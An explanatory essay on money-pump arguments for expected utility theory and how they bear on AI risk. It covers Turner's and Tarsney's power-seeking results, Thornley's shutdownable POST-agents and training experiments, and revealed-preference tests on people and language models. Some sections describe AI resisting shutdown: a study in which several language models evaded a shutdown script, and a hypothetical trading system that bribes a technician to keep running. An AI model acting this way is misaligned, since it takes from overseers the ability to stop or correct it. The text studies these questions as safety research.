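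For example, suppose Ann and Bob are a couple who must both agree to any change. A coin toss decides which of two offers they get. One gives Ann 3 and takes 1 from Bob, and the other gives Bob 3 and takes 1 from Ann. If each vetoes the offer that is bad for them, nothing changes. If they agree in advance to accept whichever offer comes, each gains 1 on average, and they act like a single agent with complete preferences.

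However, an agent with gaps in its preferences can also compare whole plans in advance. It will see that accepting both offers is better by either ranking, and accepting each offer when it comes doesn't go against the agent's preferences. Also in 2023, Sami Petersen stated a formal rule for choosing plans this way and showed that agents who follow it avoid dominated plans while their preferences stay incomplete.

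Thornley has also questioned whether exploitation would push an agent to fill the gaps in its preferences permanently. An agent that knows a better lottery is available won't choose the worse one, and an agent that doesn't know won't notice any loss that could lead it to change. He allows that a far-sighted designer might have reason to give a short-sighted agent complete preferences, but this is different from an agent correcting itself.

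### The Allais choices in a decision tree

The choices that Allais described in 1953 violate independence. In dollars, the four lotteries are:

| | 1% chance | 10% chance | 89% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L₂ | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| L₃ | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| L₄ | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer L₁ to L₂ and L₄ to L₃. No utility function over amounts of money fits both preferences. The first requires 0.11·u($1m) to be greater than 0.10·u($5m) + 0.01·u($0), and the second requires it to be smaller.

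Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested a version with smaller, hypothetical sums in 1979. Of 72 people, 82% preferred 2,400 Israeli pounds for certain to a lottery with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. They then removed a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options. Now 83% preferred a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400. Most people (61%) made both choices.

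To turn the Allais choices into a decision tree, suppose somebody draws one of 100 balls at random. If it is one of 89 particular balls, she gets a fixed prize. If it is one of the other 11, she chooses between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. When the fixed prize is $1 million, planning to take the sure million is equivalent to choosing L₁, and planning to gamble is equivalent to choosing L₂. When the fixed prize is $0, the same two plans are equivalent to choosing L₃ and L₄.

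Someone with the Allais preferences therefore plans to take the sure million in the first tree and to gamble in the second. But once she has drawn one of the 11 balls, she faces the same options in both trees. Under separability, the fixed prize she didn't get can't affect her decision, so in at least one tree she may depart from the plan she preferred.

Suppose she would take the sure million when the time comes. In the second tree, she then expects to end up with L₃ although she prefers L₄. If an exploiter offers at the start to commit her to the gamble for a small fee, she will pay, even though she could have had L₄ for free by choosing the gamble herself. If she would instead gamble when the time comes, the exploiter can do the same in the first tree by offering to commit her to the sure million.

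If she is indifferent at that point, neither trap is certain to work, but Gustafsson has another pump that doesn't depend on what she would choose there. A fair coin gives her L₃ on heads and L₂ on tails. After the toss, the exploiter will let her swap L₃ for L₄, or L₂ for L₁, for two small fees. She will accept either swap.

But with or without the swaps, her overall chances are the same: 5% for $5 million, 50% for $1 million and 45% for nothing. So when the exploiter offers before the toss to leave her alone for one fee, she pays it to avoid paying two. This assumes that one fee is better than two when the chances are otherwise the same, which even people who dislike risk should accept. Buchak, who defends the Allais preferences, accepts a stronger principle.

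This makes the pump more persuasive than an appeal to independence itself, but it still relies on the same assumptions about outcomes and separability as the pumps against the professor.

### Hammond, Machina and McClennen

In 1988, Peter Hammond derived independence from assumptions about decision trees, without supposing that anyone exploits the agent. He assumed that an agent has some acceptable choice in every finite tree, and that which lotteries she may end up with depends only on which lotteries the tree makes available, not on the order of its choices and chance events. He also assumed that she should choose in any remaining part of a tree as she would if it were the whole tree.

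Independence follows from comparing two trees. In the first, the agent chooses at the start between pA + (1 − p)C and pB + (1 − p)C. In the second, chance first gives her C with probability 1 − p, and otherwise she chooses between A and B. Both trees offer the same two lotteries, so she must choose the same one in both. But in the second tree, she must choose between A and B as if nothing had come before. So she chooses the mixture with A exactly when she would choose A over B.

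Hammond also derived a complete and transitive ranking, and had to assume continuity to get a utility function. The ranking is complete because he treats every choice as showing a preference. If an agent may choose either of two options, he counts her as indifferent between them, and Thornley rejects this step.

In 1989, Mark Machina accepted that an agent should evaluate plans by the lotteries they lead to, but he rejected separability. He argued that if someone's preferences depend on how the possible prizes combine, it makes no sense to ignore some of those prizes once they fail to occur. For example, an 89% risk of getting nothing remains part of what an agent has been through after the risk has passed. Similarly, a mother with one treat may want to toss a coin to decide which child gets it. Once the coin has favoured Abbie, she wants to give Abbie the treat rather than toss again.

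Gustafsson replies that once the outcomes include whether the child got the treat fairly, we don't need to look at branches of the tree that are no longer available. This explains the mother's behaviour well, but it is less clear what would play the role of fairness in the Allais choices. A person might say that she would be more disappointed to end up with nothing after a sure million had been on offer, but then her disappointment belongs in the outcome too.

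Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) defends resolute choice on practical grounds. A sophisticated person with the Allais preferences pays someone to commit her to the gamble. A resolute person with the same preferences takes the gamble when the time comes without paying, so she does better by the standards they both had at the start.

| | Evaluates plans only by the lotteries they lead to | Accepts separability | What happens to someone with the Allais preferences |
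|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond | yes | yes | the assumptions rule out such preferences |
| Machina and McClennen | yes | no | carries out the plan she preferred at the start |
| Sophisticated choice | no | yes | may pay to commit herself |

Johanna Thoma objects to requiring both separability and choosing the best whole plan. Separability is supported if rationality consists in getting what one prefers at each moment, and choosing the best whole plan is supported if it consists in doing well by one's initial preferences over the prospects then available, but neither idea supports both requirements. Gustafsson answers that the two standards never conflict for expected-utility maximisers, so a conflict shows only that the person's preferences are irrational. This answer works if both standards apply to everyone, but Thoma's point is that we have no reason to think they do. Someone who accepts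 only one of the standards can keep the Allais preferences.

### Continuity and infinite cases

Even Gustafsson calls his argument for continuity almost a money pump, not a full one. Suppose someone prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would not accept any chance of death to get the second bar. This person would pay a fixed fee to remove a risk of death, however small. An exploiter can make the risk as close to zero as he likes and still collect the whole fee. The argument falls short of a full money pump because the person does get something for the fee.

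Infinite series of offers seem to threaten expected-utility maximisers as well. Suppose somebody keeps offering a woman more money, and she can stop whenever she likes and keep what she has. Each offer looks worth accepting, but if she accepts them all, she has to give all the money back and pay a penalty. Gustafsson replies that she can't be rationally required to accept every offer, because if she were, she would foresee the penalty and refuse the first one. He is less sure where she should stop.

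A similar problem arises within a single choice. In 1993, Peter Wakker showed that agents who satisfy all of Savage's axioms will usually be willing to swap some act for another that is certain to turn out worse.

For example, suppose an agent thinks a hidden number is equally likely to be any positive whole number. The probability of each number must be 0, because if it were positive, enough of them together would have a probability greater than 1. Act f has utility 0 whatever the number is. Act g has utility −1/n if the number is n, so g is worse than f in every state of nature.

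Only the first 999 numbers make g worse than f by more than 1/1,000, and together they have a probability of 0. The expected utility of g is therefore at least −1/1,000. The same reasoning works for any other positive amount, so the expected utility of g is exactly 0. The agent is indifferent between f and g, so it would not object to swapping f for g, then g for an act with a utility of −2/n, then that act for one with a utility of −3/n, and so on through a million swaps.

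This can't happen with finitely many states. There would then be a smallest loss, and the worse act's expected utility would be lower by at least that amount. But Savage's axioms require infinitely many states, because the agent must be able to divide the possibilities as finely as she likes.

The problem depends both on there being infinitely many states and on the probabilities of the separate numbers adding up to 0, although the probability of getting some number is 1. An axiom of countable additivity would prevent this by requiring the probabilities of separate events to add up even over an infinite list. Savage's axioms don't include it, and an agent who accepted it could no longer treat all the whole numbers as equally likely.

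## What does this change in arguments about advanced AI?

Some writers on AI risk use expected utility theory to predict what very capable AI systems would do. In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that such systems would tend to protect themselves and gather resources, whatever their designers wanted from them. Yudkowsky later developed the part of the argument that rests on money pumps. With every step written out, it runs roughly as follows:

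1. If an agent's preferences violate one of the axioms, somebody could offer it a series of trades that leaves it with a sure loss.
2. Very capable systems will not be open to such losses.
3. So very capable systems will satisfy the axioms and, by the representation theorem, will act as if they were maximising the expectation of some utility function.
4. That utility function depends on world-states, such as how many paperclips there are at the end.
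5. Under most utility functions of this kind, a system can expect more utility if it has more resources and keeps running.
6. So very capable systems will seek resources and resist shutdown.

Step 4 relies on an unstated assumption that outcomes are world-states. Step 4 doesn't follow from the first three steps, which allow a utility function over trajectories. For example, Shah's twitching robot satisfies step 3 but ignores the charger and lets its battery run down.

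The argument also needs to restrict what counts as an outcome in step 1, because a money pump works only if the exploiter can sell the agent an outcome it already had. A writer who treats outcomes as world-states in step 1, trajectories in step 3 and world-states again in step 5 has changed the meaning of "outcome" twice.

Yudkowsky is often explicit about this in his examples. In a 2019 essay he stipulates that a man called Robert cares only about the number of lives saved, and he allows that someone may prefer one particular apple to another. But short summaries tend to leave the stipulation out. According to *Expected utility agent*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, several famous theorems suggest that agents we can't view as expected-utility agents must go in circles or make bad bets. A commenter on the entry objects that calling something an expected-utility maximiser gets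 most of its force from further assumptions. The theorems only describe an agent's attitude to uncertainty, so they have no content where there is no uncertainty.

### Would capable systems avoid exploitation?

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) rejects all the premises in the first half of the argument, though he thinks weaker versions may survive.

Step 1 fails because the argument for continuity is not a full money pump. A capable system might pay a fixed fee to remove an arbitrarily small risk without being foolish. For example, a system that cares about suffering in proportion to the number who suffer might assign infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people, and would then pay a fixed sum to avoid any chance of it. A swindler could not easily exploit this by promising infinite benefits for £100, because the system would consider whether he was lying and whether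 the £100 was more likely to prevent infinite suffering elsewhere. Bales suggests dropping continuity or keeping it as a simplifying assumption. Unlike Thornley, he suspects that the money pump for completeness works well enough for predicting AI behaviour.

The case for step 2 is that developers will work hard to make AI systems competent and will keep the systems that do best. This should remove some mistakes that hurt performance. But companies also face strong competition, and many still have boards that decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. On a board of three, for example, Alice and Bob may prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol may prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice may prefer Z to X. Presumably this does companies little harm, or voting has benefits that make up for it. A board can also refuse to reopen a question it has settled, which protects it as a plan protects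 a resolute chooser.

An exploiter has to know the system's preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the goods it wants. Someone who meets these conditions could often use fraud or threats instead, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect against those. Consistency also takes computation and effort that could go into something more useful, such as a better understanding of financial markets.

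A system may even have a reason not to make its successors consistent. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and designs a consistent successor that prefers A to C. The successor will sometimes pay to get A instead of C, even though the first system prefers C. Bales concludes that the drawbacks of full consistency plausibly outweigh the benefits. He still expects some pressure towards it, especially in situations that a system meets often. This is close to Grace's view that coherence exerts a force of unknown strength.

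Bales's last objection is that we can't infer anything about behaviour from step 3, for the reason Shah gave. To make predictions, we have to restrict the utility function. One suggestion is that advanced systems might have "broadly scoped" utility functions, which cover long periods and large areas and are hard to satisfy. A system that gets one unit of utility for every game of chess won, anywhere and at any time, could always use more computers, while a system that gets utility only for winning its current game might have little use for them. But an argument that advanced systems will have broad utility functions has to rest on facts about how people build AI. Bales adds that once we know that much about a system's goals, they may be more informative than the expected-utility model.

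### Turner's result about most utility functions

Step 5 has mathematical support. In 2021, the AI researcher Alex Turner and his colleagues proved that, in certain environments, most reward functions over states make it best to keep options open. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes one of their environments, in which an agent can first enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down permanently. Under most reward functions it avoids shutting down, because it could not reach any other state afterwards.

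The result depends on a symmetry argument, which a smaller example can show. A robot goes through one of two doors, then presses a button twice, choosing between two buttons each time. Behind the left door the buttons do nothing, so there is one end state. Behind the right door, each of the four sequences of presses leads to a different end state. Any five different utilities can be assigned to the five end states in 120 ways, each giving a different utility function. The best state is behind the right door in 96 of them, so four-fifths of these utility functions favour the right door.

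If the utility function ranges over histories of actions and observations, each sequence of button presses counts as a separate outcome, even behind the left door, where the presses have no effect. The robot can press the buttons in four sequences behind each door, so there are now eight outcomes, and the best one is equally likely to be behind either door.

| What the utility function ranges over | Outcomes behind the left door | Outcomes behind the right door | Share of reassignments that favour the right door |
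|---|---|---|---|
| End states | 1 | 4 | 4/5 |
| Histories | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |
| Histories, if the left door ends the robot's run | 1 | 4 | 4/5 |

Turner concludes that an agent's having coherent preferences over end states is some evidence that it will want to survive and keep its options open. Coherent preferences over action-observation histories are no evidence of this, because a generic utility function over histories favours nothing in particular. Since each coherent ranking of lotteries corresponds to one utility function (up to the choice of zero and unit), it doesn't matter whether we count rankings or utility functions.

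The last row of the table qualifies the even split, which requires every action to leave the agent with equally many possible histories. This condition holds if a robot behind the left door goes on "acting" to no effect. If shutdown instead ends the list of actions, there is only one history in which the robot shuts down at once and many in which it doesn't, so counting favours survival again.

A result about most utility functions doesn't automatically apply to most AI systems, because developers don't draw utility functions at random. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, makes this point against a related theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They assume that training fixes how a system behaves in situations like those it has met, and that every reward function consistent with this behaviour is equally likely. In a new situation, they can then swap the rewards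 for shutting down and for some state the agent can keep returning to. Given enough such states, most of the possible reward functions favour staying on. Thorstad replies that learning doesn't work like this. Someone who has learnt not to steal goats or garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake either, even if she has never seen one and could do many things with it besides walking away.

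### Tarsney's model of power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines how much of the claim about power holds without the special assumptions of reinforcement learning. In the model, an agent moves through a finite decision tree and ends at one of at least three outcomes. The agent maximises expected utility, has fixed utilities, and expects to go on maximising.

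We know nothing about the agent's goals, so we treat its utility function as random. Reassigning the utilities to different outcomes never changes how likely the function is, every range of utility functions has a positive probability, and the agent almost certainly cares about something. An agent's power at a point in the tree is the set of lotteries over outcomes that it can still bring about. Tarsney compares these sets in four ways, and asks how an agent with a random utility function would choose between a position X and a less powerful position Y.

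| X is more powerful than Y if | A random agent |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others too | is more likely to choose X |
| every lottery that Y offers lies strictly inside the range that X offers | chooses X with probability 1 |
| the first condition holds after we relabel the outcomes in Y | is at least as likely to choose X as Y |
| the second condition holds after we relabel the outcomes in Y | is more likely to choose X |

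The first two definitions cover several familiar cases. A destroyed agent can bring about only one lottery. If it survives, it can get roughly that lottery by doing nothing, and usually many others. Free information never shrinks the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, since the agent can ignore what it learns. Under the second definition, any random agent will also accept some small risk of a bad outcome to reach the more powerful position.

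However, many positions can't be ranked in any of these ways, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking would predict what random agents do. Suppose there are four outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out one outcome and get each of the other three with probability 1/3. In the second, it can pick one outcome to get with probability 1/2, and the other three have probability 1/6 each. An easy-to-please agent, with utility 0 for one outcome and 1 for the rest, gets an expected utility of 1 in the first position and 5/6 in the second. A hard-to-please agent, with utility 1 for one outcome and 0 for the rest, gets 1/3 in the first and 1/2 in the second. We can't say which position a random agent will probably choose unless we know how common each kind of agent is.

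The model predicts more if an agent has a good chance of absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome for certain, because no position has higher expected utility. The model predicts less in a world like ours, where nobody comes close to absolute power and seeking power is risky. Power in this sense needn't take anything from other people. If some friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with whatever toppings another suggested, they all have absolute power over the pizza.

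The model leaves open what counts as an outcome, and its implications depend heavily on this. If outcomes are complete trajectories, including the agent's actions, two different actions never lead to the same outcome, because a trajectory that starts with a step to the left can't also start with a step to the right. The first, second and fourth conditions can then never hold between the positions that two actions lead to. Only the third can, and it means only that the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position. The argument about survival also fails, because doing nothing while alive is a different trajectory from being destroyed.

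Tarsney briefly considers agents that care about their own actions. He grants that an agent with a strong enough aversion to seeking power might always refuse it. But if we know nothing about an agent, it seems as likely to be attracted to power for its own sake as averse to it, so it may still be more likely than not to choose power. He doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random or nearly random goals.

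### Which preferences should we expect?

The argument then depends on what AI systems will care about. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes distinguishes preferences over future states from preferences over trajectories, and expects advanced systems to have both. For example, a system that runs a factory might want the warehouse to be full in December, and also want its overseers to be able to correct it at every point until then. Only the first preference is about a future state. Byrnes thinks that people who argue that advanced AI is dangerous often assume it will care almost exclusively about future states, and that they need to defend this assumption.

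A critic in the comments agreed that preferences of the second kind are possible, but wanted to see the utility function. The critic argued that capable systems will maximise utility over trajectories and will be no less dangerous for it. A function that captured "stay correctable" would be complicated, and training tends to find simple ones. Designers also couldn't just tell a system to use one utility function in some situations and another elsewhere, because while using the first it would have a reason to rewrite its code so that it never switched to the second. Byrnes replied that any such mixture of preferences can go into a single utility function, and that calling the mixture a utility function implies nothing about behaviour without further assumptions. He doesn't claim to have a function that works.

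In a comment on Shah's post, Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect AI systems to have preferences about outcomes. Developers commonly train these systems in environments that grade later results. Strategies that go round in circles get worse grades, so training removes them. He thinks a similar process explains why animals behave in daily life as if they had ranked desires. This is a better argument for step 2 than the danger of swindlers, because it doesn't require anyone to exploit the system. It also supports step 4, since a system that learns from grades for results may come to care about results. But it is a prediction about what developers will reward and what systems will learn from it, and no theorem about preferences implies it.

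Another commenter imagined a class of teenagers running a pretend stock market. They don't care about ending up with pretend money, but they would love to make the share prices spell out their favourite silly numbers. They will pass up easy profits without failing at anything they want to do. Somebody answered that these students would soon run out of money, and that players who took the profits would then dominate the market. That is a good reply about who ends up with most of the money, but a weaker one about AI systems whose owners pay for them, since an owner can keep paying for a system that passes up some profits.

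A forum post from May 2026 builds on this, arguing that preferences over actions can make a system both safe and competitive. Its example is a trading system, A, whose utility depends only on profit. We can define a second system whose utility is 1 when it does what A would do in the same state, and 0 otherwise. This is Shah's construction applied to a policy that is good at something. The second system earns exactly as much as A, although its utility function doesn't mention money. We can then change that function so that the second system still gets 1 for copying A when A would do something legal, but gets 1 for making no trades when A would do something illegal.

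The example shows that an agent with preferences over actions can be as competent as one that cares only about profit, but the rule works less well. Suppose A buys shares for £100, planning to spread a false rumour and sell them for £130. Buying shares is legal, so the second system buys them too. The next day A would spread the rumour, which is illegal, so the second system does nothing. A would do the same in its position the day after, so the second system again does nothing and is stuck with shares that an honest trader might never have bought. To avoid this, it would have to look for the most profitable plan that is legal from start to finish, instead of copying A one action at a time.

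How the system adds up its scores also matters. Suppose it maximises the sum of its daily scores, and its owners will shut it down in ten days. If it obeys the law, it gets 1 each day, for a total of 10. If it bribes a technician on the first day to keep it running for 100 days, it gets 0 for that day and 99 for the rest. A utility function intended to keep it within the law has given it a reason to break the law and resist shutdown. Scoring the whole trajectory would fix this, as it did for the twitching robot, because a single illegal act would then reduce the total to 0. So preferences over actions can be safe, but only if the designer chooses the right function of the trajectory.

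The post is mostly about what people will choose to build, and it is more convincing on that question. Companies don't want systems that lose their money or break the law, so they have a reason to pay for constraints. A developer could train A first and then train a second system to imitate it within limits, at roughly twice the cost. The post accepts that daily profits are easier to grade than legality, because courts are slow. It also accepts that its case weakens as systems approach superhuman ability, partly because the unconstrained original might do serious harm before anyone had trained the imitation.

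### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes a condition on preferences over trajectories that is meant to keep an agent from resisting shutdown even if its other goals turn out badly. The condition is called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory's length is the number of steps before the agent shuts down. A POST-agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths.

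Suppose the agent likes paperclips. It prefers ten paperclips to nine if it shuts down on Monday either way. But it has no preference between nine paperclips with shutdown on Monday and one million with shutdown on Friday, or between those nine and two million on Friday, even though it prefers two million on Friday to one million on Friday. No utility function can represent these preferences, because nine paperclips on Monday would need the same utility as both Friday outcomes, whose utilities must differ. The preferences are incomplete, which is why Thornley's earlier case against the money pump for completeness matters here.

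Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. From POST and some further conditions on lotteries, he derives a principle he calls Neutrality+. Roughly, the agent maximises expected utility but ignores how its actions affect the probabilities of different trajectory lengths. It acts as you might if you were certain you could not affect your chance of dying at any moment.

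This stops the agent from giving up paperclips to avoid shutdown. Suppose it has an even chance of shutting down on Monday, with 10 paperclips, or on Friday, with 20. By giving up one paperclip, it can block the shutdown button and raise its chance of lasting until Friday to 90%.

| | If it stops on Monday | If it stops on Friday | Chance of Friday | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 20 | 50% | 15 |
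| Block the button | 9 | 19 | 90% | 18 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips blocks the button, because blocking it gives 18 expected paperclips and leaving it alone gives 15. A POST-agent that satisfies Neutrality+ compares the options separately for each trajectory length. Leaving the button alone gives 10 rather than 9 at one length and 20 rather than 19 at the other, so the agent leaves it alone. The reasoning would be the same if the agent cared about its user's bank balance instead of paperclips.

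Thornley would also like agents to be averse to resisting shutdown, but he thinks this is hard to train reliably because what counts as resisting depends on complicated human preferences. For example, an agent that avoids shutdown by manipulating its user is resisting, but one that avoids it by satisfying its user is not. It is much easier to check whether an agent chooses randomly between trajectory lengths. In response to worries about money pumps, Thornley says that a POST-agent can make plans and stick to them. Some philosophers call this irrational, but an engineer only needs to know that it is possible.

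### What experiments have shown

Thornley and his collaborators train agents to satisfy POST by giving them less reward each time they choose a length they have chosen before. The agents can't observe or remember their earlier choices, so their best strategy is to choose at random. *Towards shutdownable agents* reports tests of this method on two kinds of system.

Agents of the first kind learn to collect coins in small grid mazes, where pressing a button delays shutdown. In new mazes, they scored about 0.75 out of 1 for choosing evenly between lengths. They also collected a larger share of the coins available for the length they chose than conventionally trained agents did, by 11% or 18% depending on the learning algorithm.

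The second kind was a pair of small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Training cut Qwen's probability of choosing the longer trajectory from 0.995 to 0.487, and the model still nearly always chose the best option of whichever length it picked. A harder test used 500 prompts with the same structure as the paperclip example, which the training had not included. On these, training cut Qwen's average probability of paying to influence shutdown from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. The share of prompts on which paying was the most likely choice fell from over half to 1% or less for both models.

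These results show that the training carries over at least partly to choices between lotteries. But Neutrality requires that an agent never give up points to influence shutdown, and 0.30 is well above zero. Llama also overgeneralised, becoming reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so improved its score for every length. The prompts were about points in simple tasks, so the results are little evidence of how a system would behave if it had a real opportunity to copy itself to another server.

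A further worry is that a POST-agent might create agents that don't satisfy POST, which the condition doesn't rule out. One reply, in the discussion of the experiments, is that exact copies would inherit the same preferences, and that the original wouldn't give anything up to delay shutdown by hiding what it was doing, so people would have a good chance of noticing.

### What neutrality costs

The main objection is that people often want an agent to keep running. Thorstad compares a POST-agent to a man who reasons that he should not pay his taxes because, whether or not he goes to jail, he would rather have kept the money. The man forgets that paying affects whether he goes to jail. Similarly, a POST-agent does as well as it can for each length but ignores that it could bring about a better length.

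Suppose a coin-collecting agent can get one coin in two steps, or press a button and get 100 coins in five steps. A conventional agent presses the button. A perfectly neutral one presses it half the time and collects 50.5 coins on average. The loss has no upper limit, because the button could yield any number of coins. The measure of usefulness in the experiments doesn't capture this loss, since it compares an agent only with the best it could have done in the same number of steps. *Towards shutdownable agents* acknowledges this, but points out that an agent which collected the most coins overall would have to prefer longer trajectories, and so might resist shutdown.

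Thorstad also doubts that this sacrifice is necessary. Thornley's argument that shutdown is a hard problem relies on a theorem that assumes, among other things, that an agent is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in whether it tried to manipulate its shutdown button. This is a narrower form of step 4, because it rules out the agent caring about one kind of action. A dog that would like to eat something disgusting in the street may still drop it when its owner asks. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep working but prefer to stop if asked. A request is also evidence that carrying on would do harm.

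Experiments give some support to each side. Thorstad discusses a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models maths problems and warned them that continuing would trigger a shutdown script. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. So requests can work very well, but designers can't assume they will work on every system. Thornley intends POST as a further safeguard for when a system doesn't act on requests.

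How much an agent loses by being neutral depends on its job. A program whose user decides how long it runs has little opportunity to extend its run, so it loses little by not trying. A robot that has to recharge itself and avoid traffic could lose much more. It would still avoid a collision that would spoil its work before shutdown, but it would not give up any of that work just to last longer.

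## How well do people and language models fit the model?

Thornley and his collaborators trained their agents to have a particular pattern of preferences. Other researchers have tested how closely people and language models without such training fit the expected-utility model. Their experiments can support three claims, each of which requires a different kind of data.

| Claim | Data that could count against it |
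|---|---|
| The choices fit some utility function | Many choices from overlapping sets of options |
| The choices fit expected utility | Choices between lotteries, with known probabilities and prizes that recur |
| The agent pursues a goal over many steps | Its actions over time, including what it does when its surroundings change |

A person's single choices can fit expected-utility maximisation even if her whole trajectory does not. Even if both fit, that is little evidence of whether she is trying to achieve something in the ordinary sense, because a person who chooses consistently from every set of options may still never finish the book she is writing.

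### Dividing points between two accounts

In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) tested the first claim on 1,182 adults from an online panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person divided points between two accounts 25 times, each time by clicking on a position on a sloping line. The slope of each line determined how many points in one account she had to give up for a point in the other. At the end, a computer picked one round at random and one of the two accounts with equal chances, and the person received what she had put in that account in that round, at €0.25 a point.

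Suppose someone has 100 to spend, and points cost 1 each in account 1 and 2 each in account 2. She buys 20 points in account 1 and 40 in account 2. In another round the prices are swapped, and she buys 40 points in account 1 and 20 in account 2. In each round, she could have bought what she chose in the other round for 80 and had 20 left over. If she prefers more points to fewer, no utility function fits both choices.

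The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, the consistency condition in Afriat's theorem, rules out contradictions of this kind, including longer loops. Few people satisfy such a condition perfectly, so Afriat also proposed an index of how close they come, with 1 meaning perfect consistency. To calculate it, we shrink all the budgets by the same proportion until the contradictions disappear. In the example, this happens when each budget falls from 100 to 80, so the index is 0.8.

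The Dutch sample averaged 0.881, so the typical budget had to shrink by about 12%. In an earlier laboratory experiment with 50 lines, 93 students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954. Within the Dutch sample, younger, richer and better-educated people were more consistent. The largest of these gaps, between young and old, was about 5 percentage points.

Households also tended to have 15–19% more wealth when the person who managed their finances scored one standard deviation higher for consistency. Controlling for past income made little difference. This suggests that the index measures something that matters outside the experiment, although it doesn't show that consistency makes people richer.

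A person can have very odd preferences and still score a perfect 1 on the index, for example by putting everything in account 1 whatever it costs. Both accounts are equally likely to pay, so when account 1 is more expensive, she could get the same chance of a larger prize by putting everything in account 2. Choi and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis after adding a mirror image of every choice, with the accounts and prices swapped, and the average score fell to 0.733. The two choices in the example are mirror images of each other, so either one alone would score 1 without the added mirror image and 0.8 with it.

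A person may score low because she clicked in the wrong place, used a simple rule to save effort, or wanted something different in round 20 from what she wanted in round 3. In the last case, she might have maximised a utility function in every round, but the function changed between rounds.

### From some utility function to expected utility

A person can avoid all these contradictions and still violate expected utility. For example, she might buy 80 points in account 1 at a price of 1 each and 10 points in account 2 at a price of 2 each, then buy 55 in account 1 and 15 in account 2 when the price in account 2 rises to 3.

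These choices are consistent with some utility function. She could have afforded the second bundle in the first round, but not the first bundle in the second round, so she may prefer the first. She also puts more in the cheaper account both times.

But a risk-averse expected-utility maximiser could not choose this way, because she values an extra point in an account less the more points it already holds. In the first round she stopped at 10 points in account 2, when adding another would have meant giving up only 2 points from an account holding 80. In the second round she went on to 15, giving up 3 points each time from an account that ended with 55. The last point she added was worth less to her than the one she declined in the first round, yet she gave up more points for it, and each of those was worth more to her because the account held fewer.

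Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, looked for such violations among 3,724 people in the Dutch data and two similar American experiments. Only five people's choices exactly fitted expected utility with risk aversion.

Echenique and colleagues measured how far the others were from fitting expected utility by letting each person's beliefs about the two accounts vary from round to round, though the true odds are even. Their index e is the smallest number for which a person's choices fit expected utility if, in any round, she may treat either account as up to 1 + e times as likely as the other. In the example, e is about 0.22, because she has to act as if account 1 were about 1.22 times as likely as account 2 in the first round, and account 2 about 1.22 times as likely as account 1 in the second.

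The median e was 2.7 in the Dutch experiment and 2.5 and 2.1 in the two American ones. So a typical Dutch participant fits the model only if we let her treat one account as nearly four times as likely as the other, although she knew the chances were equal. Even some people with a perfect score on Afriat's index were far from expected utility.

These figures make the model look like a worse approximation than it is, because one careless click in 25 rounds can determine e. A statistical test that allows for some error rejected expected utility at only moderate rates. The index also doesn't identify the cause of the error, since Echenique and colleagues prove that misjudged odds, misread prices and fluctuating utilities all give the same value of e.

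Some of the departures may also be systematic. Choi and colleagues report that many people were especially attracted to equal division, which guarantees the same payment whichever account the computer picks. These people may expect to be disappointed if they get the smaller amount. The Allais choices are often defended in the same way. If we counted disappointment as part of the outcome, expected utility might fit these people better.

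The outcomes in these experiments are sums of money, so the tests cover only end-state utilities. A person who wanted her 25 clicks to trace a pattern on the screen would look inconsistent, even if she succeeded. The analysis also treats every round as a separate choice. Since only one round pays, this is harmless for someone who satisfies independence, but someone who violates it might have reason to balance one round against another. Nobody had to carry out a plan, so the data can't show whether anyone was good at pursuing a goal.

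### Language models choosing between pairs of outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested the first two claims on 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation." They presented two at a time to a model as observations about the state of the world, asked which state it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and also reversed the order of the options.

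A model may answer the same question differently each time, so they fitted a utility function that allows for randomness. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If μ(x) is 1 above μ(y) and the square root is also 1, the model chooses x 84% of the time.

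Language models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had preferences that fitted a utility function better and were less often cyclic. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle.

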